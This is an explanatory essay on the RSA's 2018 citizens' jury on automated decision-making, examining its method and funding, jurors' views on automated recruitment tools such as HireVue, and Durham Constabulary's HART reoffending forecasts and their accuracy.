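# The RSA citizens' jury on automated decision-making in criminal justice and recruitment

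## Who ran the jury, and how did it work?

In 2018 the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a British charity, ran a citizens' jury on the use of computers in decisions about people, under the name of the Forum for Ethical AI. In a citizens' jury, a small and diverse group of the public hears evidence, questions the specialists who give it, deliberates, and answers a set question. Up to 29 people spent four days on this jury, and their question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paid for the process. The fullest account is the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019.

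An automated decision system (ADS) is a computer system that makes or informs a decision about a person or business. It may or may not use AI. Most people have encountered one when applying for a loan. Software uses the applicant's financial history to calculate a score that estimates the chance of repayment, and the bank uses that score to decide whether to lend, sometimes after a member of staff has looked at the file. The software counts as an ADS whether it refuses the loan itself or only gives staff the score.

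DeepMind's support came through Ethics & Society, a research unit the company launched in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that the unit would fund outside research as well as doing its own, and that it should help society to "anticipate and direct the impact of AI". They also wrote that all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control, and the jurors later asked for something very similar.

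The RSA first announced "a series of citizens' juries" on criminal justice and "democratic debate", which covered such things as the targeting of voters with tailored adverts. It later dropped democratic debate and added hiring and healthcare alongside criminal justice. In its 2019 press release the RSA still referred to "citizens' juries dealing with different contexts", but on its project page it mentions a single jury, and the account in the 2019 report is plainly of one panel working through all three sectors. The difference matters because separate juries independently reaching the same view would have been a kind of replication, which the project did not have.

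### Why a jury and not a poll?

The RSA also commissioned a YouGov poll, which questioned 2,074 UK adults online on 16 and 17 April 2018, a month before the jury met, and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Balaram, Greenham and Leonard's *Artificial Intelligence*, the RSA's 2018 report on the project, found that 9% of respondents were familiar with automated decision systems in criminal justice and 14% with those in the workplace. Each use was opposed by 60% of respondents, while 12% supported the use in criminal justice and 11% the use in the workplace. Support was somewhat higher for use in healthcare, with 20% in favour and 48% against.

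Those figures make a fair case for doing something other than polling. Some 83% of the sample said they were unfamiliar with such systems in criminal justice, yet one question later most of them gave an opinion on the matter. They had little to base it on beyond the questionnaire, which offered an example (whether to grant a defendant bail or recommend rehabilitation) and a short preamble about AI's potential to "further reduce the need for human judgement". Such opinions are real, but a poll cannot show how they would hold up after a morning spent questioning the people who run the system. A conversation is also better suited to exploring puzzling answers, such as why people care more about the process than the technology. When YouGov asked what would increase support, 36% picked a right to an explanation of the organisation's steps in reaching a decision, only 20% picked a rule that the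 technology must be explainable to a layperson, and 29% said that nothing on the list would help.

Balaram and colleagues argued that public dialogue suits topics that are controversial, involve trade-offs and "cannot be resolved with facts alone". Jurors, unlike respondents, are asked to think on behalf of the wider community and look for common ground. The team also criticised ordinary public consultation, which they thought tends to come after something has gone wrong. Their approach drew on an idea from Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab. Many automated systems have a "human in the loop", a person who considers the output and can depart from it before a decision takes effect. Rahwan wanted "society in the loop" as well, meaning that the public should settle the larger trade-offs inside such systems, for instance between security and privacy. The RSA hoped to find out whether a jury could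 do this, and whether public bodies might one day hold one before introducing a contentious system.

In a 2019 blog post, *talk about artificial intelligence*, the RSA called the jury "a relatively novel experiment". It was novel because of its subject, since citizens' juries were already an established form. The RSA modelled this one on its own Citizens' Economic Council, after which the Bank of England set up citizens' panels.

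### The four days

A recruitment agency found the jurors. The RSA listed the quotas in its published FAQ: people from across the regions of England and Wales, with slightly more from densely populated regions; a 50:50 gender split; at least 20% from ethnic minorities; at least 20% with a disability; and a range of ages, social backgrounds and attitudes to AI. On a jury of 29, each 20% minimum meant at least six people.

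The quota on attitudes had a side effect. The RSA aimed for a roughly equal split between people who felt positive, neutral and negative about technology, which makes for a better argument in the room. It probably also gave the jury a friendlier starting point than the country's, at least on criminal justice, where opponents outnumbered supporters by five to one in the YouGov sample. (A general attitude to technology is not the same thing as a view on bail decisions, so the comparison is loose.)

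The jury first met over a long weekend, from the Friday evening through 12 and 13 May 2018, and then for single days on 2 June and 13 October. Between 25 and 29 jurors took part throughout. Jurors received £175 for the weekend, £80 for the June session and £100 for the October one, and the RSA covered travel, accommodation and some meals. Diane Beddoes, an experienced facilitator from outside the RSA, helped design the sessions and led them. RSA staff, whom she had trained to stay neutral, supported her and took notes. A nine-member advisory panel, chaired by Simon Burall of the public-dialogue programme Sciencewise, reviewed the materials and format. Its other members came from universities, business, government and the think tank Doteveryone.

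Before turning to computers, the jurors talked in small groups about how they make decisions themselves, from choosing a bank for a savings account to deciding whether an elderly parent should go into residential care. Some said they decided on impulse, others methodically, and some went with their gut and worked out the reasons afterwards. They struggled to say how confident a person should be before acting, but readily agreed that no way of deciding is free of mistakes. This was a sensible warm-up, but it arguably also framed the later discussion, because it is easier to judge a machine favourably after talking about human error.

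Jess Montgomery, a policy adviser at the Royal Society (the UK's academy of sciences, which is separate from the RSA), then explained the terms. She compared an algorithm to a recipe, a series of instructions that results in an output. With older software, a programmer had to specify each ingredient and exactly how to combine and cook them. A machine-learning algorithm, given enough data, can learn how to solve the problem. Some jurors, particularly older ones, struggled with this idea because they could not see how anyone keeps control of a system that teaches itself.

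The jurors also tried some examples of AI: the assistant Siri, a drawing tool that guesses what the user is sketching, and a chapter of Harry Potter produced with a predictive-text keyboard. The RSA noticed that this eased some people's fear of human-like AI, because they saw how hard it was to get even one narrow task right. This was in 2018, and a jury trying the assistants of 2026 would probably draw a different lesson.

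After a series of expert talks, the jurors moved to small-table discussions of three words that the RSA uses in its own particular way:

- **Transparency**: the organisation tells people that it uses an ADS, and how.
- **Explainability**: people get meaningful information about the system's logic, in a form most of them understand.
- **Clarity**: people know what a decision means for them, who answers for it and how to challenge it.

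In the loan example, a bank is transparent if it tells a rejected applicant that software scored the application. It gives an explanation if it adds that two missed payments lowered the score. It provides clarity only if the applicant also knows what the refusal leads to, whom to complain to, and what happens if the complaint fails.

Most of the remaining evidence came through case studies. An employment lawyer presented on hiring, and Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy body at Cambridge, presented on healthcare. Sheena Urwin of Durham Constabulary and the academic Marion Oswald presented the force's tool for predicting reoffending. Over the four days, the jurors heard and questioned 24 expert witnesses, and their questions were noticeably harder by the second full day.

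### Objections to the method

A commenter on the first announcement asked how independent the exercise was of DeepMind and Alphabet. The RSA replied that its own team was running the project and would set up a separate advisory board. It later added that it keeps editorial control of every project, and that funders may share their views on the same basis as civil servants, trade unions or anybody else. In 2019 it said that DeepMind had commissioned the jury but "played no role in the process of devising or delivering" it. The first announcement had said that the two organisations would "co-produce" the events, so either the arrangement changed or the original wording was imprecise.

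Nothing in the RSA's publications suggests that DeepMind pressured anyone, but the RSA designed all the safeguards itself. It picked the advisory panel, chose the witnesses with the panel's help, and admitted no outside observers, citing lack of space and the jurors' comfort. Outsiders therefore have to trust that it kept editorial control. A funder can also benefit without changing the text. A list of conditions for using AI is much more useful to a company that builds it than a refusal, and the question put to a jury strongly influences which of the two it produces.

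The RSA's research team set that question, having agreed the focus on automated decisions with its advisers. The RSA concedes, as a general drawback of citizens' juries, that the issue is "often framed in a top-down manner" and may not be the one participants care about most. Its defence is that a clear question turned loose talk about the ethics of AI into practical conditions, and that seems right. The price shows in the RSA's own account, though. Anxiety about machines taking people's jobs ran through all the sessions. The facilitators treated it as a distraction, gave some jurors "constant reassurance" that these systems were there to support staff, and steered the talk back by pointing to the jury question, which hung on the wall throughout. (Unemployment found its way into the final conditions anyway.)

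In 2018, Balaram and colleagues wrote that the jurors "will not be weighing in on whether these systems should be used" but would consider what public agencies could do to make the systems transparent, fair and accountable. That is hard to reconcile with the words "if any". Balaram and colleagues also wrote in the same report that the conveners had not determined the answer in advance, and the RSA never explained how the two statements fit together. The jurors evidently felt free to ask who had decided "that we need this", but they produced a set of conditions for use. In 2019, the RSA suggested that a future jury could consider whether to permit automated decision systems in criminal justice at all, which reads rather like an admission that this jury had not settled the matter.

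Later organisers have been more open about steering jurors away from that question. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury of Brussels residents on a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages. They told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do the job at all, because theirs was an AI research project. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The researchers largely accept the criticism, and also concede that their jury's guiding principles looked much like the abstract lists that expert bodies write without involving the public.

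Witnesses, like the question, can shape a jury's verdict. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a one-day jury of twelve people held in the summer of 2019. Two of the three researchers were the expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator. Kennedy's talk covered five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems, and the last risk was that people defer to a system because it looks objective. Most of the questions afterwards were about that risk. The jurors then added six criteria for trustworthy systems to their list, four of which followed directly from it. None of the six made the top five that morning, but "human fail-safes" came fifth in the jury's final answer. The facilitator also had an influence, because she condensed long spoken remarks into short phrases for the list. The link between the talk and the verdict is unusually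 easy to trace, but nobody ran a second jury without the fifth risk, so this example can't prove that the talk changed the result.

The RSA's jurors wanted a human in the loop after witnesses and facilitators had repeatedly assured them that the systems only support a human's decision. Some of this demand may simply repeat what they had been told. That can't explain all of it, because at least one juror flatly rejected the reassurance, saying, "It's not informing; it's making decisions for you. People are lazy."

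The balance of the evidence is harder to judge. The RSA says witnesses should cover the spectrum of key perspectives on an issue, and it relies for this on the advisory group, which helped to choose them. But it names only a handful of the 24 witnesses, so a reader cannot check. Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, put their slides and notes online. Of the two witnesses the RSA names on the Durham tool, Urwin oversaw its use and Oswald had helped to write a framework for deploying it. Oswald put searching questions about the tool to the jurors, so the evidence was not simply promotional, but the RSA mentions no witness who opposed the tool.

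The RSA describes its jurors inconsistently in the 2019 report, as "randomly selected" or "representative" in some passages and "not strictly representative" in others. They were recruited to quotas, which is not random selection because an agency fills its quotas from the people it can reach who are willing to come. Drawing lots would not have entirely removed this self-selection. Pop Stefanija and Heyman used a lottery, but they drew from about 100 people who had volunteered, and only nine of the 20 selected were there at the end. The RSA kept a much larger share of its jurors.

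Before the jury had finished, the RSA replied on this point that representation differs from representativeness. It asked jurors to represent their community by thinking beyond their own interests, and says it never claimed that they matched the population statistically. That is a good answer to anyone who wants percentages from 29 people, but it doesn't address the word "randomly". The RSA also accepted that the experiences of minorities tend to get lost in a rough cross-section of the public, so it held two separate workshops with young people from ethnic minorities. It originally planned to use these to test the jury's conclusions before a final event in October 2018. They took place in November 2018 and February 2019, after the jurors' last meeting, so the jurors could not change anything in response.

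RSA staff summarised the discussion after each session, and jurors checked the summary at the start of the next one and could change it. The 2019 report is based on those summaries. The RSA acknowledges its facilitators' part in the synthesis and suggests that future jurors might keep their own records. No session followed the one in October, and the RSA describes no other way for jurors to approve that day's summary. The RSA had said beforehand that the jury would answer in a statement that jurors would present to decision-makers themselves, but the public received the RSA's own account, which attributes views to "some citizens" and "many jurors". HeRC, a health-data research centre in Manchester, reports that in UK juries on AI explanations in early 2019, every juror voted online and independently after each scenario on how much an explanation mattered. Such votes can oversimplify a discussion,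 but they show how many jurors support a finding.

The RSA also lacked numbers to support its claims about deliberation. Balaram and colleagues promised to survey the jurors to measure the difference that informed dialogue makes, but the 2019 report contains no survey results. It gives impressions instead. The process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns", one juror felt that opinions had converged, and another had come away with "more questions and uncertainty". Yet in its press release the RSA concluded that public engagement could "improve these numbers significantly", referring to YouGov's figures for awareness and opposition. Awareness would surely rise, but opposition might well rise too, and a survey of the jurors could have helped to show whether it would. When Kennedy and colleagues tracked their own jurors' feelings through the day, none reported feeling more positive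 after the first discussion, and those who had started out negative felt it more strongly.

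## What did jurors say about automated hiring, and what explanations did they want?

The employment lawyer who presented the hiring case study said afterwards that the discussion was far more emotive than he had expected. The lawyer, whom the RSA does not name, specialised in discrimination, and his firm worked both with companies that develop AI tools and with employers that use them. Most of the YouGov sample opposed using ADS in the workplace, but some jurors liked much of what he described.

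He argued that software could be more consistent than people. Sifting job applications takes a lot of labour, and even a single recruiter is unlikely to treat every application exactly the same, let alone a team of them. Even the time of day can affect the result. Software "doesn't get tired, sick or distracted", so an employer with thousands of applicants might trust it to apply one standard to all of them when shortlisting. This becomes a problem if the software has learned the unconscious biases of earlier recruiters, and a worse one if nobody can explain how it reached a result that looks discriminatory.

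Most of these tools scanned written applications. The lawyer also described a newer product from HireVue, an American company that records candidates answering interview questions on video. At the time, its software took account of tone of voice and facial expression to predict how well someone would do the job, based on a comparison with the employer's existing staff. One juror asked, "If a company is predominantly white and male, will it favour these characteristics?"

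### How a score can copy a workforce

It can, even if the software never learns anyone's sex. The following invented example uses rugby because rugby has nothing to do with the job.

1. A firm has 100 staff, 90 men and 10 women, who do the job equally well. It picks its 20 top performers as the model for new recruits. Eighteen are men and two are women.
2. Half of the men at the firm mention rugby on their CVs, and none of the women do. So nine of the 20 top performers, or 45%, mention rugby.
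3. Two hundred equally able people apply, 100 men and 100 women. Fifty of the men and five of the women mention rugby, which is 27.5% of applicants.
4. The software compares the two groups, finds rugby more common among top performers than among applicants, and adds a point for it.
5. The firm interviews the 55 highest scorers. If the applicants are level on everything else, it will interview 50 men and five women. That is 91% men, almost exactly the make-up of the current staff.

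One fix is to compare the top performers with their colleagues instead of with the applicants. Among the other 80 staff, 36 mention rugby, which is again 45%, so the software would find no link with performance and give rugby no weight. But this only works if the managers chose the top 20 fairly. If they favoured the people they play rugby with, rugby would again appear to be linked to talent, and the data would not reveal the favouritism. Another juror raised this problem, asking, "Who is determining what a 'top performer' is?" The juror thought that was hard to define for many jobs other than sales.

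The jurors did not get a full answer. At a later session, some worried that an ADS would fail to appreciate human qualities such as creativity. A speaker from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, assured them that AI could recognise such qualities by finding patterns that correlate with the best employees. But this is the same procedure that goes wrong at the invented firm.

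### Suspicion, with an exception for pay

Several jurors stressed that employers should look for the "right fit" as well as the right qualifications, and some thought that only another person could judge personality. Jurors were suspicious of video interviews, although these can in principle help by letting candidates show something of themselves in the first round. They also doubted the behavioural science behind the scoring. The RSA cites a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, that likened such scientific claims to phrenology.

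Jurors wanted to know the criteria behind a candidate's score, to guard against bias. The lawyer pointed out that too much disclosure lets applicants game the system, and that ordinary recruitment is not very transparent either. Jurors accepted both points but recognised that nobody can appeal against a decision without some explanation of it.

Jurors wanted an outside regulator. They would trust an employer that built its own software more if a regulator oversaw it and set guidelines on testing, staff training and complaints. They assumed an employer that bought its software would know even less about running it responsibly, and so would need the guidelines more. They also raised the idea of external audits, which would partly avoid the problem of applicants gaming the criteria, since an auditor can inspect criteria that applicants never see.

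Jurors were noticeably warmer towards using an ADS to decide on pay rises and promotions, at least when the alternative was leaving the decision entirely to line managers. One woman said she would prefer an ADS because she believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age. Jurors may have been warmer here because employees know which manager the software would replace, while applicants are comparing it with a stranger. The lawyer warned them that a system that helps pick people for promotion could also indicate whom to let go, and that employers such as Amazon were already using tracking technology to inform such decisions. He concluded that people should still drive recruitment, with limited support from AI.

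### Feedback that an applicant can use

The ICO sent a speaker because the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, were preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The two bodies joined the RSA for a session on what people would want to be told if an employer used an ADS in deciding to reject them.

Jurors wanted specific feedback on why they had not reached the next round, so that they could do better next time. Employers give little feedback at the first stage of an application, and jurors hoped software would make it quicker and more useful. They asked for a simple explanation, with a link to technical detail for those who wanted it. Some said they might have more confidence in a system if the employer disclosed how long it had been in place.

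A counterfactual explanation fits this request well. It describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, for instance "you would have reached the interview with one more year of experience in customer service". The applicant learns something to act on, and the employer does not have to publish its whole scoring formula. Such an explanation can also be strong evidence for a complaint, a use the RSA does not mention. For example, a rejected woman at the invented firm might learn that she would have got an interview if her CV had mentioned rugby.

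In healthcare, by contrast, jurors had been enthusiastic about most uses of AI and less concerned about transparency. The RSA attributes this to their trust in the NHS and its regulation, and to their awareness that the NHS is short of money. The organisers therefore chose a harder, hypothetical case, in which AI predicts whether a patient would benefit from a treatment and the patient may lose out as a result.

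In the medical case, jurors wanted to know the policy behind the decision, such as the minimum probability of benefit required for doctors to offer the treatment, and why the NHS had set that threshold. They also wanted to know about any alternatives and how to challenge the decision, and they wanted someone capable of empathy to tell the patient in person. Some thought a counterfactual explanation would be wrong in this case because a patient can do little about the factors behind the decision. One juror said that hiring is "about changing things", but that "acceptance of the decision" is what matters in a medical case.

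### Two juries that voted

The ICO soon put the question of explanations to two more juries, in Coventry and Manchester, which it commissioned with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* dates them to February and March 2019. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days, with the same programme, witnesses and facilitators. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population. They also tried to match the jurors' comfort with automation to the answers in the RSA's YouGov poll, which guarded against a panel that favoured automation better than the RSA's equal split did.

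The jurors had to say whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, one expert witness argued for accuracy and another for explanation, while others covered the law and the trade-off itself. Jurors then chose between three imaginary systems:

- **System A** was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation.
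- **System B** was 85% accurate and gave a partial one.
- **System C** was 95% accurate and gave none.

They made this choice in four scenarios. The criminal justice scenario, which involved choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution, closely resembled the Durham scheme that the RSA's jurors had discussed. The votes below come from *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The last column counts jurors who thought it very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation.

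| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In hiring, 27 of the 36 gave up at least ten percentage points of accuracy to get some explanation. Their reasons were much like those of the RSA's jurors. An explanation would help applicants improve, let them challenge a wrong decision, and help show that there was no bias.

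However, the hiring result is less reliable than it looks from the totals. Van der Veer and colleagues report that 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems. Both juries heard the same week of evidence. They agreed on the medical scenarios, so the method can produce a stable answer, but the answer on hiring evidently depends a good deal on who is on the jury. The RSA convened only one jury, so it could not make this comparison.

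These jurors cared little about explanations in medicine, whereas the RSA's jurors had wanted a careful account of a refused treatment. I think the difference is mostly due to the examples used.

 

A stroke patient wants the right diagnosis quickly, and the kidney scenario invited jurors to picture the person who gets the kidney. One Coventry group compared getting the kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came up in. A patient still on the waiting list might well want to know more. What people want to know seems to depend less on the sector than on whether a decision goes against them and whether they can do anything about it.

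The ICO concedes that some experts consider the trade-off a false dichotomy, because there are ways to explain even highly accurate systems. It kept the choice stark to find out how much jurors valued explanations. It is also unclear what "95% accurate" would mean for a shortlist. Doctors can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

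The 2019 jurors also expected less of AI than the RSA's jurors, who had hoped software would give them better feedback than recruiters did. Only one of the 36 jurors in 2019 wanted AI decisions explained in settings where a human would not normally give an explanation. In March 2019 the ICO showed the juries' findings to people from industry, who generally thought the demands were achievable. Some said that firms used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost.

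### Recruitment tools since the jury

Later events supported the jurors' suspicion of HireVue's facial analysis. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission, arguing that its tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue dropped the feature in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021 (Maurer, 2021).

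HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote in *Industry leadership* that visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than the other elements of the assessment did, and added little once software had become better at analysing language. According to her figures, reported by Kahn (2021) in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These are the company's own numbers, but it had no obvious reason to understate the value of something it had been selling.

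HireVue also published a largely favourable outside audit of one of its assessments, but the auditors recommended looking into possible bias against candidates with different accents. They also found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the software had difficulty scoring and passed to human reviewers. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) noted that the company was still using candidates' intonation.

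In Britain, the best recent evidence is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report based on conversations with more than 30 employers. None of its examples involved detecting emotions in video interviews. But some employers used software to evaluate the language, tone and content of candidates' speech and predict their personality type, according to the *Key findings* chapter. The jurors' doubts about the science would apply to much of that too.

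More importantly, the evidence suggested that many employers were letting their tools make decisions, although most told the ICO that the tools only supported them. The RSA's jurors heard the same claim repeatedly. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how this happens. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review everyone. Pressed for time, the manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button, the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, which attract extra legal safeguards. So human consideration often goes only to successful candidates, although the unsuccessful ones are those who need it.

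Applicants were not getting the explanations that jurors wanted either. They could usually tell that an employer was using a tool, because they had to play its games or answer its questions. But most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to tell them how the tool processed their information, and many employers had not fully checked whether the tools' results were biased. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes cruder faults found in earlier audits of the companies that make such tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name.

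The ICO does part of what jurors wanted an outside regulator to do. It made almost 300 recommendations after those audits in 2024. In 2026 it wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that they have committed to acting on its recommendations. But the employers in *Recruitment rewired* had volunteered to talk, so they may well be more careful than most. The ICO also examined their procedures but not what happened to applicants.

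The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms. Its *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. That undercuts the lawyer's best argument for software, its consistency. It also weakens the case for counterfactual explanations, because advice to gain another year's experience is little use if resubmitting the same CV might have been enough. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than those written by people, even when the AI-written ones left out obvious information, so applicants can evidently game such a system even if nobody discloses the criteria.

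## What did jurors say about risk scores and facial recognition in policing?

In the policing case study, the jurors examined the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary was already using on people it had arrested. The force had built it with criminologists at the University of Cambridge to forecast whether each person would commit an offence over the next two years. "High risk" meant a forecast of a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, "moderate risk" meant a lesser offence, and "low risk" meant none.

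The forecast affected who could join Checkpoint, a programme that offered people a four-month contract with the police instead of prosecution. Anyone who kept to the contract, with help from staff called Navigators, avoided a criminal conviction. Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, told the jurors that the force had designed Checkpoint before HART, to deal with a "revolving door" in which people committed minor offences, received a conditional discharge in court and reoffended before it ran out. After this had happened a few times, some went to prison.

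Only people with a moderate forecast could join, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, an article in WIRED UK. The force hoped to reduce their risk from moderate to low. A custody officer, who decides what happens to someone after arrest, made the decision after considering the forecast and other information.

### How HART made a forecast

HART was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the answers of many decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of questions (is this person under 25? have the police arrested them before?) that ends in one of the three categories. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic forecasting of offender dangerousness for police custody officers*, describes how it worked:

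1. The developers took about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012 and looked up what each person did over the following two years.
2. The software built 509 trees from these records. Each tree used a random selection of the cases and of the 34 predictors, so the trees differed from one another.
3. For each newly arrested person, every tree produced one vote for high, moderate or low. The category with the most votes became the forecast.

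Most of the predictors concerned past offending. The others included age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports on the person.

Urwin then ran the finished model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 to compare its forecasts with what actually happened. One 24-year-old man, who was later convicted of murder, received 414 votes for high risk. Other forecasts were much closer, though the risk label alone does not show the margin. The model rated one person high risk by 248 votes to 242, and the police did not arrest them again in the next two years. It rated another low risk by 198 votes to 196, and the police later arrested them for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm.

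A court acquitted the person in the arson case, but the study still counts the case as serious reoffending because it measured arrests, not convictions. Urwin describes three cases in which HART forecast a low risk and the person was then arrested for a serious offence, none of which led to a conviction. So HART was partly forecasting whom the police would arrest, which is not quite the same as who would commit a crime.

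### What jurors asked about it

Marion Oswald, then at the University of Winchester, asked the jurors whether each piece of data, such as gender, was relevant to the decision, and whether the results discriminated against particular groups. She pointed out that a forecast groups someone with people who have similar records, many of whom went on to offend, but does not establish what that person will do. She also asked how anybody could argue with a result they couldn't understand, and whether custody sergeants would still decide fairly once they had been told to use the tool.

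Postcodes were the most controversial predictor. Jurors worried that they would bias the results. This could happen if the police responded to forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes. They would arrest more people there, and those arrests would go into the next version of the model, which would then rate the same postcodes as even riskier. A 2017 draft paper that Urwin co-wrote on HART had already described this loop, and WIRED UK reported that the force was removing one of its two postcode predictors.

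The RSA's account of the session doesn't mention that Durham had also bought profiles of postcodes from the data company Experian. The campaign group Fair Trials later publicised the profiles' names, which included "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". HART did not use race as a predictor, but *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complex model can still pick up race through other data.

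Jurors also asked whether a sergeant could overrule the tool and whether it would replace custody officers. The witnesses repeatedly assured them that HART only supported a human's decision. This partly answered jurors who feared that nobody could reason with a computer as they might with a sergeant or a judge. But there was little evidence behind the assurance. Urwin had told MPs in December 2017 that officers did go against the forecasts, but she could not say how often. It is also unclear how much discretion officers had if only a moderate forecast made someone eligible for Checkpoint.

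If HART helped decide someone's case, jurors wanted that person to receive a good description of Checkpoint and its entry criteria, a list of the data used, and the main reasons for the risk category. One juror said, "he needs to know what data specific to him is being input". Many disliked counterfactual explanations here, because people can do little or nothing about their criminal record or their postcode. It is no comfort to hear that you would have qualified with fewer convictions. Jurors also wanted audits and an appeal to a human. In serious cases, they thought an officer should explain the decision in person. (The two juries that the ICO commissioned in 2019 cared more about explanations in a very similar scenario than in any of their other three.)

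The RSA does not describe any automated court system in detail. Courts come up in the YouGov poll's bail example and in a remark by a juror who would be comfortable with AI "as a backup, and an aid, for the judge". The jury's views on criminal justice therefore mostly concern the police, and probably shouldn't be applied to sentencing.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Some jurors were sceptical of HART's accuracy, which the RSA gives as 62%, and they debated how accurate such a tool should have to be. A single percentage isn't enough to decide that, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. The table below restates Urwin's results for 2013 as numbers per 1,000 custody events. The columns show the most serious kind of offence the police arrested the person for in the next two years.

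| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right in 628 cases out of 1,000 (63 + 325 + 240). Labelling everybody "moderate" would have been right in 483.

The developers most wanted to avoid errors like the seven in the bottom left, where HART forecast a low risk and a serious offence followed. Random forests let developers set in advance how many mistakes of one kind they will accept to avoid a mistake of another kind. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who built HART with the force, told the University of Cambridge that the model was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error".

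That is true in that about 98% of the people with a low forecast did not go on to a serious offence. But the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because serious offences are uncommon and labelling everybody "low" would have scored 88%. The measure also excludes the 49 people whom HART rated as moderate before a serious offence, who were eligible for Checkpoint. HART identified 53% of those who went on to a serious offence, compared with the 73% its developers estimated when they built it.

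This caution disadvantaged people whom HART rated too highly. Of the 185 with a high forecast, 122 did not go on to commit a serious offence. A hundred of those 122 committed a lesser one, which made them the people Checkpoint was for, and they made up about a fifth of that group. Kent and colleagues describe this as a value judgement built into the model, which puts less weight on restricting a fairly harmless person than on releasing a dangerous one. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it is a public question rather than a technical one, and the kind of trade-off the RSA had hoped a jury could help to settle. The RSA reports that jurors debated what level of accuracy was acceptable, but does not report that anyone asked them which mistakes were worse.

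The RSA also wrote that HART was undergoing "independent validation". Urwin's study used independent data, which had not been used to build the model, but the people involved were not independent. Urwin was in charge of introducing HART, and Barnes supervised her thesis. Kent and colleagues recommend that police forces rely on evaluations by people who did not develop the tool.

### The end of HART

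One juror wanted to know whether a desk sergeant working without the tool would "come to the same decision as the machine". Durham had its officers record their own forecasts, and *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that officers and HART agreed only 55.5% of the time. Officers tended to avoid the extremes and chose "moderate" in 61.4% of cases.

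Results comparing HART's accuracy with the officers' did not appear until 2022. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%. Barnes also valued HART's consistency, since each officer develops different rules of thumb.

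The 53.8% figure is well below the result for 2013, probably in part because the model was out of date. Urwin had already noticed that sexual offences made up a sharply rising share of recorded crime in Durham after 2012, so a model built on earlier years was forecasting for a different pattern of offending. Checkpoint may also have lowered the figure, because if someone with a moderate forecast joined and stopped offending, the forecast would count as wrong.

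Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended. Thompson reports that the force cited the resources needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model" and to comply with ethical and legal oversight. The cost was probably hard to justify for a tool that had to be rebuilt regularly and did only slightly better than the officers.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that Durham police used the tool to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times, and that 3,292 of the results were "high". Fair Trials dates the assessments to between 2016 and 2021, and Kent and colleagues, citing Fair Trials, also give 2021 as the end date. September 2020 seems a more reliable end date because it is more specific and comes with the force's own explanation.

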